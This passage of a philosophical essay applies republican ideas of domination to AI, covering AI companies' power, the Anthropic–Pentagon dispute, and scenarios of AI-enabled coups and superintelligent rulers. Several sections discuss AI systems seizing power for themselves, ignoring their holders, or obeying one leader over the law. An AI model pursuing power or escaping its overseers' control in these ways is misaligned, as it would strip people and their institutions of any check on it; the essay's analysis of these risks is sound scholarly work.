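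Penney also fitted trend lines to the two periods, but the result depends heavily on one article, the page on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during the wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. With that page included, views dropped by about a third in June 2013 and then followed much the same trend as before. Without it, views had been rising by 41,000 a month, then dropped by about a quarter and went on falling by some 26,000 a month. Both results are consistent with a lasting loss of readers, but only the second suggests that the loss kept growing.

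Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15 per cent that June. Penney subtracts this and concludes that a drop of about 10 per cent remains. News events may account for some of that remaining drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have drawn readers to articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint, so the typical respondent was slightly more likely to keep reading about a topic than to avoid it. Penney still takes the score as a sign that people would avoid the topics, because the other ratings in the survey were lower.

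Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) found a smaller effect on Google searches. The study covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, and people rated how much trouble each term might cause them. According to Tucker's account in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, American searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5 per cent. The data came from Google Trends, which gives a term's relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so they are less exact than Wikipedia's. Some people concluded that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration.

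Other behaviour hardly changed. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014. Their use of Tor, a tool that hides what people do online, rose by up to 10 per cent, but only in the third to fifth weeks after the disclosures. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 per cent in the first week, then fell below their original level. The birth of Prince George that July caused a much larger jump in searches than PRISM did. These results are compatible with Penney's, because someone who stops reading about bombs no longer has that reading to hide. Still, they make it unlikely that the disclosures greatly frightened most people.

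The studies give modest support to Skinner's claim that people hold back without being told to. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and no official had threatened the readers. But they do not show that an unused power takes away freedom. Readers may have feared ending up on a watch list, and someone who defines freedom as non-interference can count that risk too. The agency was also already using its power by collecting data, which arguably replaced the option of reading unobserved with that of reading under observation.

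### Cunning and servility

Mary Wollstonecraft thought that dependence teaches people to manipulate as well as to obey. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, she wrote that girls learn from their mothers to win men's protection through cunning and outward obedience, and that wives who depend absolutely on their husbands will be "cunning, mean, and selfish". A wife may use cunning to get what she wants from a husband who controls nearly everything, without thinking herself inferior. This harms the husband too, because he cannot tell whether she is fond of him or manipulating him.

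In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill asked why servility should be a moral fault if servile people sacrifice only their own interests. He answered, and restated in *Self-respect reconsidered*, that they fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they do not know they have them or value them too little. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, summarises his argument as holding that this failure violates a duty to oneself. By Hill's definition, a slave who smiles and bows to avoid a whipping is not servile if he knows that nobody has the right to own him, and neither is a cunning wife who knows that she deserves better. Flattery and self-censorship can therefore be sensible ways to cope with a master, without the mistake about one's own worth that makes a person servile.

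Hill's best-known example is the Deferential Wife, whose description Garnett quotes in *Ghost-Written Lives*. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he wants to see, and moves to another city for his career, treating her own friendships as unimportant. She forms few interests or ideals of her own, and she is proud to serve him.

Garnett points out that a servile wife's husband may have no power to coerce her. If she could leave him tomorrow with enough money to live on and no damage to her reputation, he would not dominate her by Pettit's definition, however servile she was.

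Garnett thinks the deferential wife still lacks autonomy, or self-government, but that philosophers have struggled to explain why. If self-government means acting on your deepest values, she may govern herself, because deference may be one of those values. If it means acting on correct values, it is unclear why it should be called self-government. Garnett proposes that she lacks autonomy because she treats her husband's wishes as weighty reasons to act, whatever they are, and so allows him to rule her. She may have autonomously chosen a life with less autonomy. This explains what is troubling about her marriage without stretching the idea of domination to cover it. It also means that laws limiting her husband's power would not help her.

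### Contented and defiant slaves

Frederick Douglass describes in his *Narrative* how Colonel Lloyd, who owned too many slaves to know them all by sight, met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man did not recognise him and said no. A few weeks later the overseer told the man that he was being sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. Douglass says that, because of such incidents, slaves almost always told anyone who asked that they were contented and their masters were kind.

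A slave who says he is contented may only be saying so out of caution, and even a kind master who wants the truth will have trouble learning it. Some slaves may really have been contented. On Pettit's view this did not free them, any more than a prisoner can free himself by learning to like prison. Tacitus might have added that captivity itself can produce contentment. But if republicans treated both complaints and contentment as signs of domination, nothing people said could count as evidence against their view. They do better to ask whether the master can sell the slave, which does not depend on how the slave feels.

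Douglass himself became a defiant slave at sixteen, when he fought Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking slaves' resistance. The fight lasted nearly two hours, and Covey never whipped him again. Douglass wrote that however long he remained a slave in form, he could never again be a slave in fact. This was true of his spirit, and his defiance also reduced the interference he suffered. But his master could still send him anywhere, and later took most of his wages in Baltimore, so by the republican definition he remained a slave in fact until he escaped in 1838.

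Servility is an unreliable sign of domination if dominated people can be defiant and undominated people can be servile. People also defer to others out of love, ambition or timidity. Pettit answers that his eyeball test excludes such motives, because it counts only good reasons for fear or deference that come from someone else's power to interfere. He puts the wish for patronage in the same class as the wish for affection.

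Patronage is a harder case than affection. A painter who flatters one collector among many may simply be ambitious. But if one collector decides whose work every gallery in the country shows, she needs his approval to earn a living from her work and has good reason to fear him. An observer could not tell from the flattery alone which situation she was in, and would have to find out what the collector could do to her.

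Pettit adds that local standards decide what counts as a good reason. This allows for differences in how much risk people ordinarily accept, but it could also hide domination. Where people have bowed to the same family for centuries, they may regard bowing as good manners and see nothing to fear in the family's power. If their standards settled the matter, they could count as free just because they were used to being dominated. Pettit could avoid this result by using local standards to judge only how much protection is enough, not whether the family has a power that people need protection from.

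### Domination without servility

If servility were the main thing wrong with domination, people who did not know about a power over them would have little to complain of. Skinner's position leads toward this conclusion, because he says in another footnote that dependence restricts our liberty only in combination with our awareness of it. If so, Americans who had never heard of PRISM lost no liberty to it in 2012, and the journalists who exposed it helped to make them less free. Pettit can say instead that the NSA's power already made them less free, if nothing adequately checked it, and that the journalists gave them a chance to object.

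Pettit's view is more plausible here, but it makes servility at most an additional harm. Internet users who knew nothing of PRISM could not have censored themselves because of it. Douglass was still unfree after his fight with Covey, although he had recovered his self-respect, whereas a servile slave lacks both freedom and self-respect. Servility therefore helps explain why domination is so often degrading, but it does not explain why domination is always a loss of freedom.

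When people know that their master is kind and reliable, even self-censorship may disappear. They can still complain that someone else has the last word about their lives, and there is evidence that people care about this for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, describes an experiment with pairs of players in which one player could keep or hand over the right to make a decision that affected both players' earnings. That player stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make to be given the decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and giving it up should have seemed equally attractive.

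The same players later put a price on two lotteries, one offering the earnings they could have expected from keeping the decision and the other those from giving it up, without a decision to make in either. If they had cared only about earnings, they would have valued both equally. On average, they valued the second about 17 per cent more, so in the first part they had been willing to sacrifice roughly that much to stay in charge.

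Some of them may have enjoyed having power over a partner as well as making up their own minds. The partner would also have actually made the decision. A master who could decide for people but always lets them decide for themselves takes away less than such a partner would, and people might pay less to be rid of him.

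## Whether the holders of powerful AI are masters

Whether an AI holder is a master depends on which of people's choices it could interfere with, what it would lose by doing so, and what external check could stop it. The answers for an AI company in late 2026 are very different from those for a government that has replaced most of its officials and soldiers with machines, or for one person who controls a superintelligence.

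### AI companies in late 2026

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's idea of domination to the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that ring advertisements won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master.

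The comparison is weak by Hamilton's own standard. He says that unjust interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and no advertiser intends to ruin a proposal. His case against the executives who direct the algorithms is stronger, because they could knowingly promote or hide content. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cut off his access. Hamilton grants that this may seem reasonable, but points out that a company had taken a potential candidate off the ballot.

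AI companies can also change what their models will help with, or keep their best models for themselves. Stanger (2026) objects in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that one firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on, and decides alone who may use it and on what terms. She writes that "benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship", and considers this arrangement authoritarian in structure whatever the managers intend.

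Stanger says that users have "no exit and no voice", but this is an exaggeration for most of them. Someone who dislikes one company's terms can subscribe to a rival's model the same day, though she can't transfer the months of conversations and corrections that made the old model useful.

Hamilton has two replies to the argument that users can leave. Some services are so widespread that avoiding them would mean almost giving up the internet, and people who do leave still live under politicians and laws influenced by everyone else's use of those services. The first reply is more convincing for Google's email and document storage than for a chatbot with several close competitors. The second applies to AI models too, because switching suppliers doesn't change the answers that other voters receive.

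Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another way out. Stanger reports that a chip NVIDIA and Microsoft announced in May 2026 lets a home computer run a model approaching frontier capability. She adds that running an AI agent at home does not change who holds the power if the vendor can still revise the agent's permissions. Open-weight models avoid this problem because their developers cannot take back downloaded copies. A company that exploited its customers could therefore lose some of them to models it doesn't control.

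This is less of a check on what companies do with models they have not released, which may be more capable than anything people can download. The largest models also need more hardware than a home computer has. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Someone who stops relying on an AI company may therefore depend on a cloud company instead.

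AI companies depend on their staff, who can resign or speak out. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers included OpenAI researchers. Employees follow their own consciences and do not answer to the public, but a company that needs them cannot ignore them.

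The law constrains the holders of powerful AI unevenly. The European Union restricts how large platforms gather data and requires them to police content. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. Stanger complains that the test for choosing those models is classified and that the government will not publish the detailed rules. Officials may learn of a dangerous model this way, but citizens cannot contest the rules because they are not allowed to read them.

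With all these checks in place, an AI company dominates some people and hardly affects the freedom of others. It has considerable power over a small firm that built its only product on the company's model and cannot afford to rebuild it, but very little over someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent much of 2026 in dispute with the Pentagon over how the US military could use them. Anthropic barred its customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,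 three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

S&P Global reported the Pentagon's argument that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. This is an argument republicans should take seriously, because voters had not chosen Anthropic to set military policy. But besides looking for another supplier, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its contractors' work for the department, and Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars. In Pettit's terms, declining to buy Claude would have been turning down an offer, whereas penalising Anthropic for its refusal was interference.

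Whether the Pentagon also dominated Anthropic depends on what the courts can do about such a penalty, and so far they have disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

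In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor that openly enforces restrictions is the kind of risk the law covers.

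Anthropic has petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

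The Americans whom the military might have watched took no part in the dispute. Existing law still protected them, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. But they depended on the company's goodwill for protection from any surveillance that the law allows, and the company could have accepted the Pentagon's terms in February.

### A pause on new models

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement.

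In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay about the decision to pause, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to steer it safely. He may well be right. The pause also did not make people less free, because a company that holds back a new product does not change their existing options.

The republican concern is that the company can also end the pause at its own discretion. Suppose a released model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital's patients cannot make Anthropic wait until its safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait at all. Stanger made a similar point about Anthropic's earlier decision, in April, to offer its most capable model to only about 50 partners. She allows that the decision may have been responsible, but objects that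 one private firm made it without public deliberation or any accountability.

The company faced some outside pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. Protesters can embarrass a company, but they can't inspect its models or order it to withhold them, and they depend on it for much of what they know. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei said of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He has asked legislators to require outside testing and other limits, which would give people a check that doesn't depend on his views.

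### Influence or mastery

Someone who trusts markets could reply that AI companies have influence over people but are not their masters. A company can refuse to sell its product, but it cannot tax, conscript or imprison anyone. It has to obey the law, and its customers can refuse to buy.

Hamilton considers the related objection that newspapers and television have long been able to shape opinion, and agrees that they may also threaten republican freedom. But if everyone who can sway opinion dominates others, we can't distinguish a master from a popular columnist. Pettit's definition avoids this problem, because someone who tries to persuade you without threats or deception leaves your options as they were.

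On this view, the state is the more likely master, and the Pentagon dispute supports that claim. Anthropic has no power over the government comparable to the government's power over it. The company could deny the military two uses of one product, whereas the government could shut the company out of a whole market and, if it wanted the technology badly enough, try to take the company over by law.

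However, companies have sometimes acquired the powers of a state. Stanger gives the example of the East India Company, which collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people in the eighteenth century, before the British Crown took over. An AI company could gain similar powers if governments relied on its systems for policing and defence and the company kept control of them. For now, "influence" fairly describes the power AI companies have over most people, but not the power a government would have if it ran its police and army with the same systems.

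### Rulers who no longer need collaborators

Until now, even despots have had to rule through other people. A ruler's order passes through officials, officers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse, delay or leak it, or desert. The ruler therefore has to keep enough of them willing, by paying them, persuading them, or not giving orders they would find intolerable, and this limits what he can do to everyone else.

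In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit. Once machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader can replace the people who might refuse with systems that obey only him. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy without anyone else's support.

Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of twenty officials, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12 per cent. If obedient machines replace fifteen of the officials, the chance rises to 59 per cent, and if they replace all twenty, no one is left to refuse. In practice officials watch what their colleagues do, and rulers promote the loyal ones, so the true chances would be different, but they would still rise as machines replaced people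 who might have refused.

The same applies to company leaders. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders of projects this large have had to convince many people that their work was at least acceptable. Stead and Hobbs add that company heads have depended on boards and senior executives, as heads of state have depended on generals and intelligence services.

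Collaborators have often failed to restrain rulers. Officials helped to return runaway slaves, and soldiers have carried out massacres. On Pettit's account, the reluctance of such people to obey could not by itself make anyone free, because citizens did not control them. But a ruler could not remove that reluctance just by changing his mind, and elections and court judgments limited him only because enough officials were willing to enforce them.

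A government that no longer needed its officials or soldiers could interfere with nearly every basic liberty. It could stop someone's payments, close a newspaper or make an arrest, and doing so would take only some of its machines' time. Judges might still sit, but their rulings would protect people only if the machines obeyed the court over the leader. Stead and Hobbs write that power gained through AI causes harm only when someone uses it in a way that disempowers others. But republicans would say that people had lost their freedom by the time the ruler no longer needed anyone who could refuse him.

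Developers could build machines that refuse illegal orders. 80,000 Hours warns against the opposite design, in which military AI is loyal to an official instead of the law. But a machine that refuses orders checks its holder only if he cannot retrain or replace it. Governments also may not want such machines, since the Pentagon won its September case partly because its restrictions might make Claude unreliable.

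No government has yet replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI, and power might stay more widely spread than these arguments suggest. 80,000 Hours mentions that more companies could reach the frontier, that competition could give ordinary people access to very capable models, and that AI could make government more transparent. One leader would also find it harder to misuse an army that bought its AI systems from several rival companies under rules that courts could enforce.

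### Machines that don't have to conspire

Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson that the runner's neighbours cannot easily combine, because they don't know each other's wishes, have no plan and risk exposure if they ask. These obstacles don't apply to AI systems that obey one holder. The holder can give them all the same plan at once, without the risk that any of them will report him.

The holder of a million obedient AI systems already has the power to interfere, whereas a million neighbours only might form a group that has it. The holder also passes Kolodny's stricter test, because his decision alone would be enough to bring about the interference.

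Citizens who wanted to resist a ruler who holds powerful AI would have to find one another and agree on a plan, and his systems could search their messages for organisers. Lovett and Pettit rely on people's ability to resist an unconstitutional government, but large protests and strikes often succeed because soldiers won't attack the crowd or the government can't manage without the strikers. Pettit's objection to La Boétie was that a despot's subjects cannot count on one another to stop obeying. Under a fully automated government, even if they all stopped at once, the machines would continue to carry out the ruler's orders.

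### One person in control of a superintelligence

A person with sole control of a superintelligence could interfere with any choice other people make, with almost no effort or risk. If the system could run without human labour, the controller would not need staff or customers. No rival would be strong enough to resist, and no court would have anyone to enforce its rulings. The controller's power would be arbitrary on every republican account of arbitrary power, so he would dominate everyone, however well he treated them.

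Simpson pointed out that even kings are vulnerable to people who band together, but machines could protect whoever controls powerful AI against any group of people. The controller would then have everyone else at his mercy without being vulnerable to them, so even philosophers who deny that equals can dominate each other could call him a master.

The holder of a powerful AI would be a master only if he really controlled the system. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers AI systems that seize power for themselves, and counts illegitimate power over people as domination even if no one uses it. A superintelligence that could ignore its holder would dominate him along with everyone else. If it obeyed all his orders except terrible ones, and he could not change this, he would face an external check, but the people it protected would have no control over it either.

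Bales argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and finds the case for expecting this to be speculative. Sole control also seems unlikely while several companies remain close together at the frontier. But according to 80,000 Hours, the first project to automate AI research might improve its systems so quickly that its competitors never caught up, and even a short lead might then be decisive. If one person controlled that project, his power might be limited only by his own character and any restrictions he had built into the system and could not undo.

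## Whether it matters that an all-powerful ruler is good

Anyone with sole control of a superintelligence, or a superintelligence that ruled on its own, would be everyone's master. Many people would mind this only if the ruler were cruel or foolish. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might "decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet.

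### Pets of a friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that people should not want to be the pets of a superintelligent AI, however kind it was. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) reconstructs his argument as follows. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices and we could not control whether it did. So we should not want one to exist.

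Sparrow considers whether the AI's friendliness could make its power harmless. The AI might interfere only when this was in people's interests, but it would still be a dictator. It might also ask people what they wanted and take their answers seriously. Sparrow replies that citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power when it fails to convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. He doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

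Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what reform could achieve. When a human institution dominates people, republicans want to restructure its oversight, narrow its powers or replace its officials. Rost thinks these remedies have nothing to fix if the domination comes from the AI's superior ability itself. Rost is right about an AI that already governs. But ability alone does not let an AI dominate anyone, since people could consult a brilliant system that could not act on its own and that they could switch off.

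An AI designed only to make people's lives go well would have no reason to care whether they were free in the republican sense. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this point using a contrast from Pettit's 1997 book between escaping interference only because powerful people happen to be fond of you and having protection that does not depend on their feelings. If people live equally well in both conditions, an AI that values only their welfare will have no preference between the two.

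### Whether God would be a master

Luck replies that Sparrow's premises also imply that God's existence would be unwelcome. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that God is also perfectly good, because such a being would know which action was best and nothing irrational would keep him from doing it.

Each of Sparrow's reasons seems to apply to this God. He would interfere only for good reasons, and he might listen to people first, but they could not control whether he interfered, remove him, or look him in the eye as equals. Anyone Sparrow has convinced should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people, including some atheists, to find this hard to accept.

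Republicans could accept it. They could also point out that people will decide whether to build a superintelligence, but not whether God exists. And God is good by definition in Luck's example, while an AI would be good only if its makers had solved a difficult engineering problem. Richard Price, a Christian minister, held that people under a kind human master are not free, and he presumably did not think that believing in God committed him to calling everyone a slave. But these differences do not explain why a perfectly good ruler's power would be objectionable in itself, which is Luck's question.

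Luck himself argues that people should not want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. People grow decadent on the wealth it helps them create, and to protect their luxury they destroy or subjugate every other civilisation in the galaxy. In a second version, the AI can act against human interests when this is right, and it stops the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks its future is clearly better. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while a ruler can still interfere for the right reasons.

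Republicans already allow the state to stop people from attacking others, and they hold that it dominates no one if citizens share control of it. Shared control would not protect the victims in Luck's story, because all of humanity favours the attack and the victims have no vote. Only a power that humans did not control could have saved them. But the story justifies giving an AI such power only over how humanity treats outsiders, not over what people do with their own lives.

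Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some arbitrary power over their children, since removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. But Gheaus wants child-rearing to involve as little domination as possible, and children eventually grow up, while a superintelligence's subjects might remain in its care for ever. Luck acknowledges that adults lack the vulnerability that makes such power over children acceptable, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

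### An AI that cannot want to do harm

Perhaps engineers could make an AI that could not want to hurt people. Sparrow suspects that such an AI would not be an agent, and so would not be truly intelligent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. God could not want anything immoral, and philosophers do not usually think this makes him less of an agent.

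It is less clear whether such an AI would still have the power to harm people. Sparrow thinks it would, because it could hurt us if it wanted to. But that is not enough to show that it has the power. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if he wanted to, but he cannot bring himself to want to, so it is natural to say he is unable to. Pettit holds that a disabling phobia removes an option, while a moral commitment leaves it open. So the question is whether the AI's friendliness would be more like a phobia or a conscience. If the AI could reconsider and change its mind, it would have the power to harm us and merely decline to use it.

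Suppose an AI's friendliness were as fixed as the deepest phobia. Whether it dominated people would then depend on what exactly it was unable to do. If it could not act against people's interests, it might still have to decide what those interests were. It could forbid a dangerous sport or end an unhappy marriage, sincerely believing that this was best. Its subjects would be in Andrea's position when Bob keeps her key because he has decided that she drinks too much. If the AI could not override people's decisions about their own lives, it would not dominate them in those decisions. But it would hardly be a ruler any more, and someone would still have to settle what it should do when one person's decision affected another.

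The builders could also misunderstand what people need. If they fixed the AI's motives permanently, nobody could correct the mistake. If they left a way to change those motives, whoever could change them would have power over everyone the AI governed. *The Veto Variable* mentions a further difficulty without trying to resolve it. A human who can overrule an AI at any time, for any reason, has arbitrary power over it, which would also be objectionable if domination could wrong the AI.

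After describing how a state should limit private and public domination, Pettit conceded in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep such a system going. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may conflict with Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be only rhetorical. Either way, the remark gives little support to the idea of an all-powerful AI. Pettit worried that humans might be too weak to maintain a system of checks on power, and incorruptible machines that helped run that system would also be subject to its checks.

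### Machines that give out resources

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei considered how people might live once AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply than they could. One possibility was a large basic income for everyone. Another was an economy of AI systems that would give humans huge amounts of resources according to what the systems thought "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately derived from human values. Amodei offered these as guesses, said each had many possible problems, and thought nobody had yet imagined the right answer.

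Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answered in *All Watched Over* (July 2026). He notes Amodei's uncertainty, but says that AIs in this role would be like parents to humans, providing for them and deciding how to reward or punish them. This looks to him close to a benevolent dictatorship. The title of Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan that inspired Californian computer enthusiasts in the 1970s. Barak points out that these enthusiasts wanted small, cheap machines to replace the large, expensive ones that companies such as IBM made.

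Barak expects AI systems to become far more intelligent than people, and he worries that power will by default become concentrated in a few organisations or in the AI itself. He doesn't think people have to accept this. He argues that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. He concludes that a model's good personality is no substitute for democracy, and that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence. He accepts that the risks of AI are real, but notes that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away freedom.

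Barak's comparison with a dictator depends on whether voters could change what the AI systems rewarded. Amodei left this open, though he was imagining a world in which liberal democracy had already become the dominant form of government. If voters could change the rewards, the systems would be administering a public policy, as a benefits office does. Otherwise, voters would have to please the systems to prosper, even if the systems were generous and the voters still elected a parliament.

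Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, has since expressed doubt that our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. Barak sees this doubt as a reason to divide the power, while others who share it would rather entrust the power to very few people.

### A human ruler with an obedient AI

Carter and Shnayderman thought it wildly unrealistic that a master could be kind and reliable enough to leave his slave virtually as free as anyone else. A person who ruled the world with the help of a loyal superintelligence might come closer to this than any master in history has. There is a serious argument that, if AI obeys whoever controls it, one secure ruler would be less dangerous than the alternatives.

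The argument starts from why past rulers were cruel. Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly for income, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo to get rubber. Deposed kings were often killed, so kings crushed potential rivals. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such fears, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Most people feel at least some goodwill towards others, and a little would be enough for such a ruler to do this.

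Rulers have also caused terrible suffering through ignorance. In the late 1950s a Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, and did it by slaughtering so many animals that production later collapsed. Subordinates lie to dictators because telling the truth is dangerous, but a loyal AI would have nothing to fear. A ruler could ask it whether his critics were right, and over decades or centuries he might become wiser and kinder. If medicine kept him alive that long, Sidney's warning about a good king's heirs would matter much less.

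The last part of the argument is that the alternatives to a single all-powerful ruler could also be dangerous. If many people had AI systems that could invent new weapons, everyone's safety would depend on either finding a defence against every such weapon or having someone watch everybody, which would concentrate power again. If only a few rulers had such systems, each would have to fear the others, and the most ruthless might win.

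Defenders of this view do not think a single ruler would be safe. One puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that whoever gained control would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. He admits that these figures are guesses and would prefer that nobody built such an AI until there were better plans. Even a 1 to 10 per cent chance is a very large risk when the result might be impossible to undo.

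Critics of the argument can use Leopold too. He ruled Belgium as a constitutional monarch and the Congo as his private possession, and he treated the Belgians far better during the same years. His character was the same in both places, but his power was more limited in Belgium. The optimists can answer that he wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without forced labour. But a ruler who does not need people has less reason to keep them, even if he also has less reason to exploit them. American settlers had little use for Native Americans' work and drove them out to take their land.

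A ruler may also want things that wealth can't supply. He might want admiration, or want everyone to share his religion. A well-meaning ruler could do great harm by trying to reform people against their will. He could also replace them with new creatures he liked better.

Honest advice helps only a ruler who wants it. Powerful people often choose subordinates who agree with them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that governments can object to AI systems with built-in limits. A ruler could tell his AI to be more tactful, and after some years he might hear nothing unwelcome. If he did want frank advice, his views might come to depend on the outlook the AI's makers had given it. The AI could lead him towards greater generosity or towards a strange ideology, and he might be equally satisfied with either.

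### Whether power changes people

Nobody has observed a person with absolute and permanently secure power, so the claim that such power would improve people is an extrapolation. Psychologists can give volunteers a little power for a short time, or study managers and officials, who still have superiors and rivals. We can't learn much from either method about a ruler who would never again need anyone's cooperation.

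The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Frederick Douglass thought that having power over him as a slave turned Sophia Auld from a kind woman into an angry one. Optimists could reply that her power was not secure, since her husband could overrule her. But Douglass was a child of about eight who posed no danger to her, and having power over him still seems to have changed her.

Fear makes many rulers worse, as optimists say, but safety need not make them better. People often improve because someone they have hurt objects, leaves or refuses to help them again. An all-powerful ruler could hear the objection but would never have to change to get what he wanted. If an obedient machine granted a three-year-old's every wish, few parents would expect the child to grow up considerate. An adult starts with a more developed conscience but might also stop improving morally.

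### Good and bad autocrats

Economists have better evidence on how much a country's fortunes depend on its ruler. Bad times can bring down a leader, so a change in growth may be the cause of a new government rather than its effect. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader.

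Growth did change by more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is better by one standard deviation, a typical difference in quality between leaders, raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. After twenty years, that would make a country about a third richer than it would have been. They found this effect in autocracies but not in democracies, and it seemed strongest where the autocrat had no parties or legislature to contest his rule. So it matters whether an unchecked ruler is good, and it matters less when a ruler's power is checked.

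Average results don't show how much risk an autocrat's subjects bear. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* uses records from more than 180 states, going back to 1789, and finds that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. NYU Development Research Institute's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* points out that autocracies also have the worst failures. It contrasts Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, the kind of success that admirers of autocracy tend to remember, with Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who ruled the Central African Republic.

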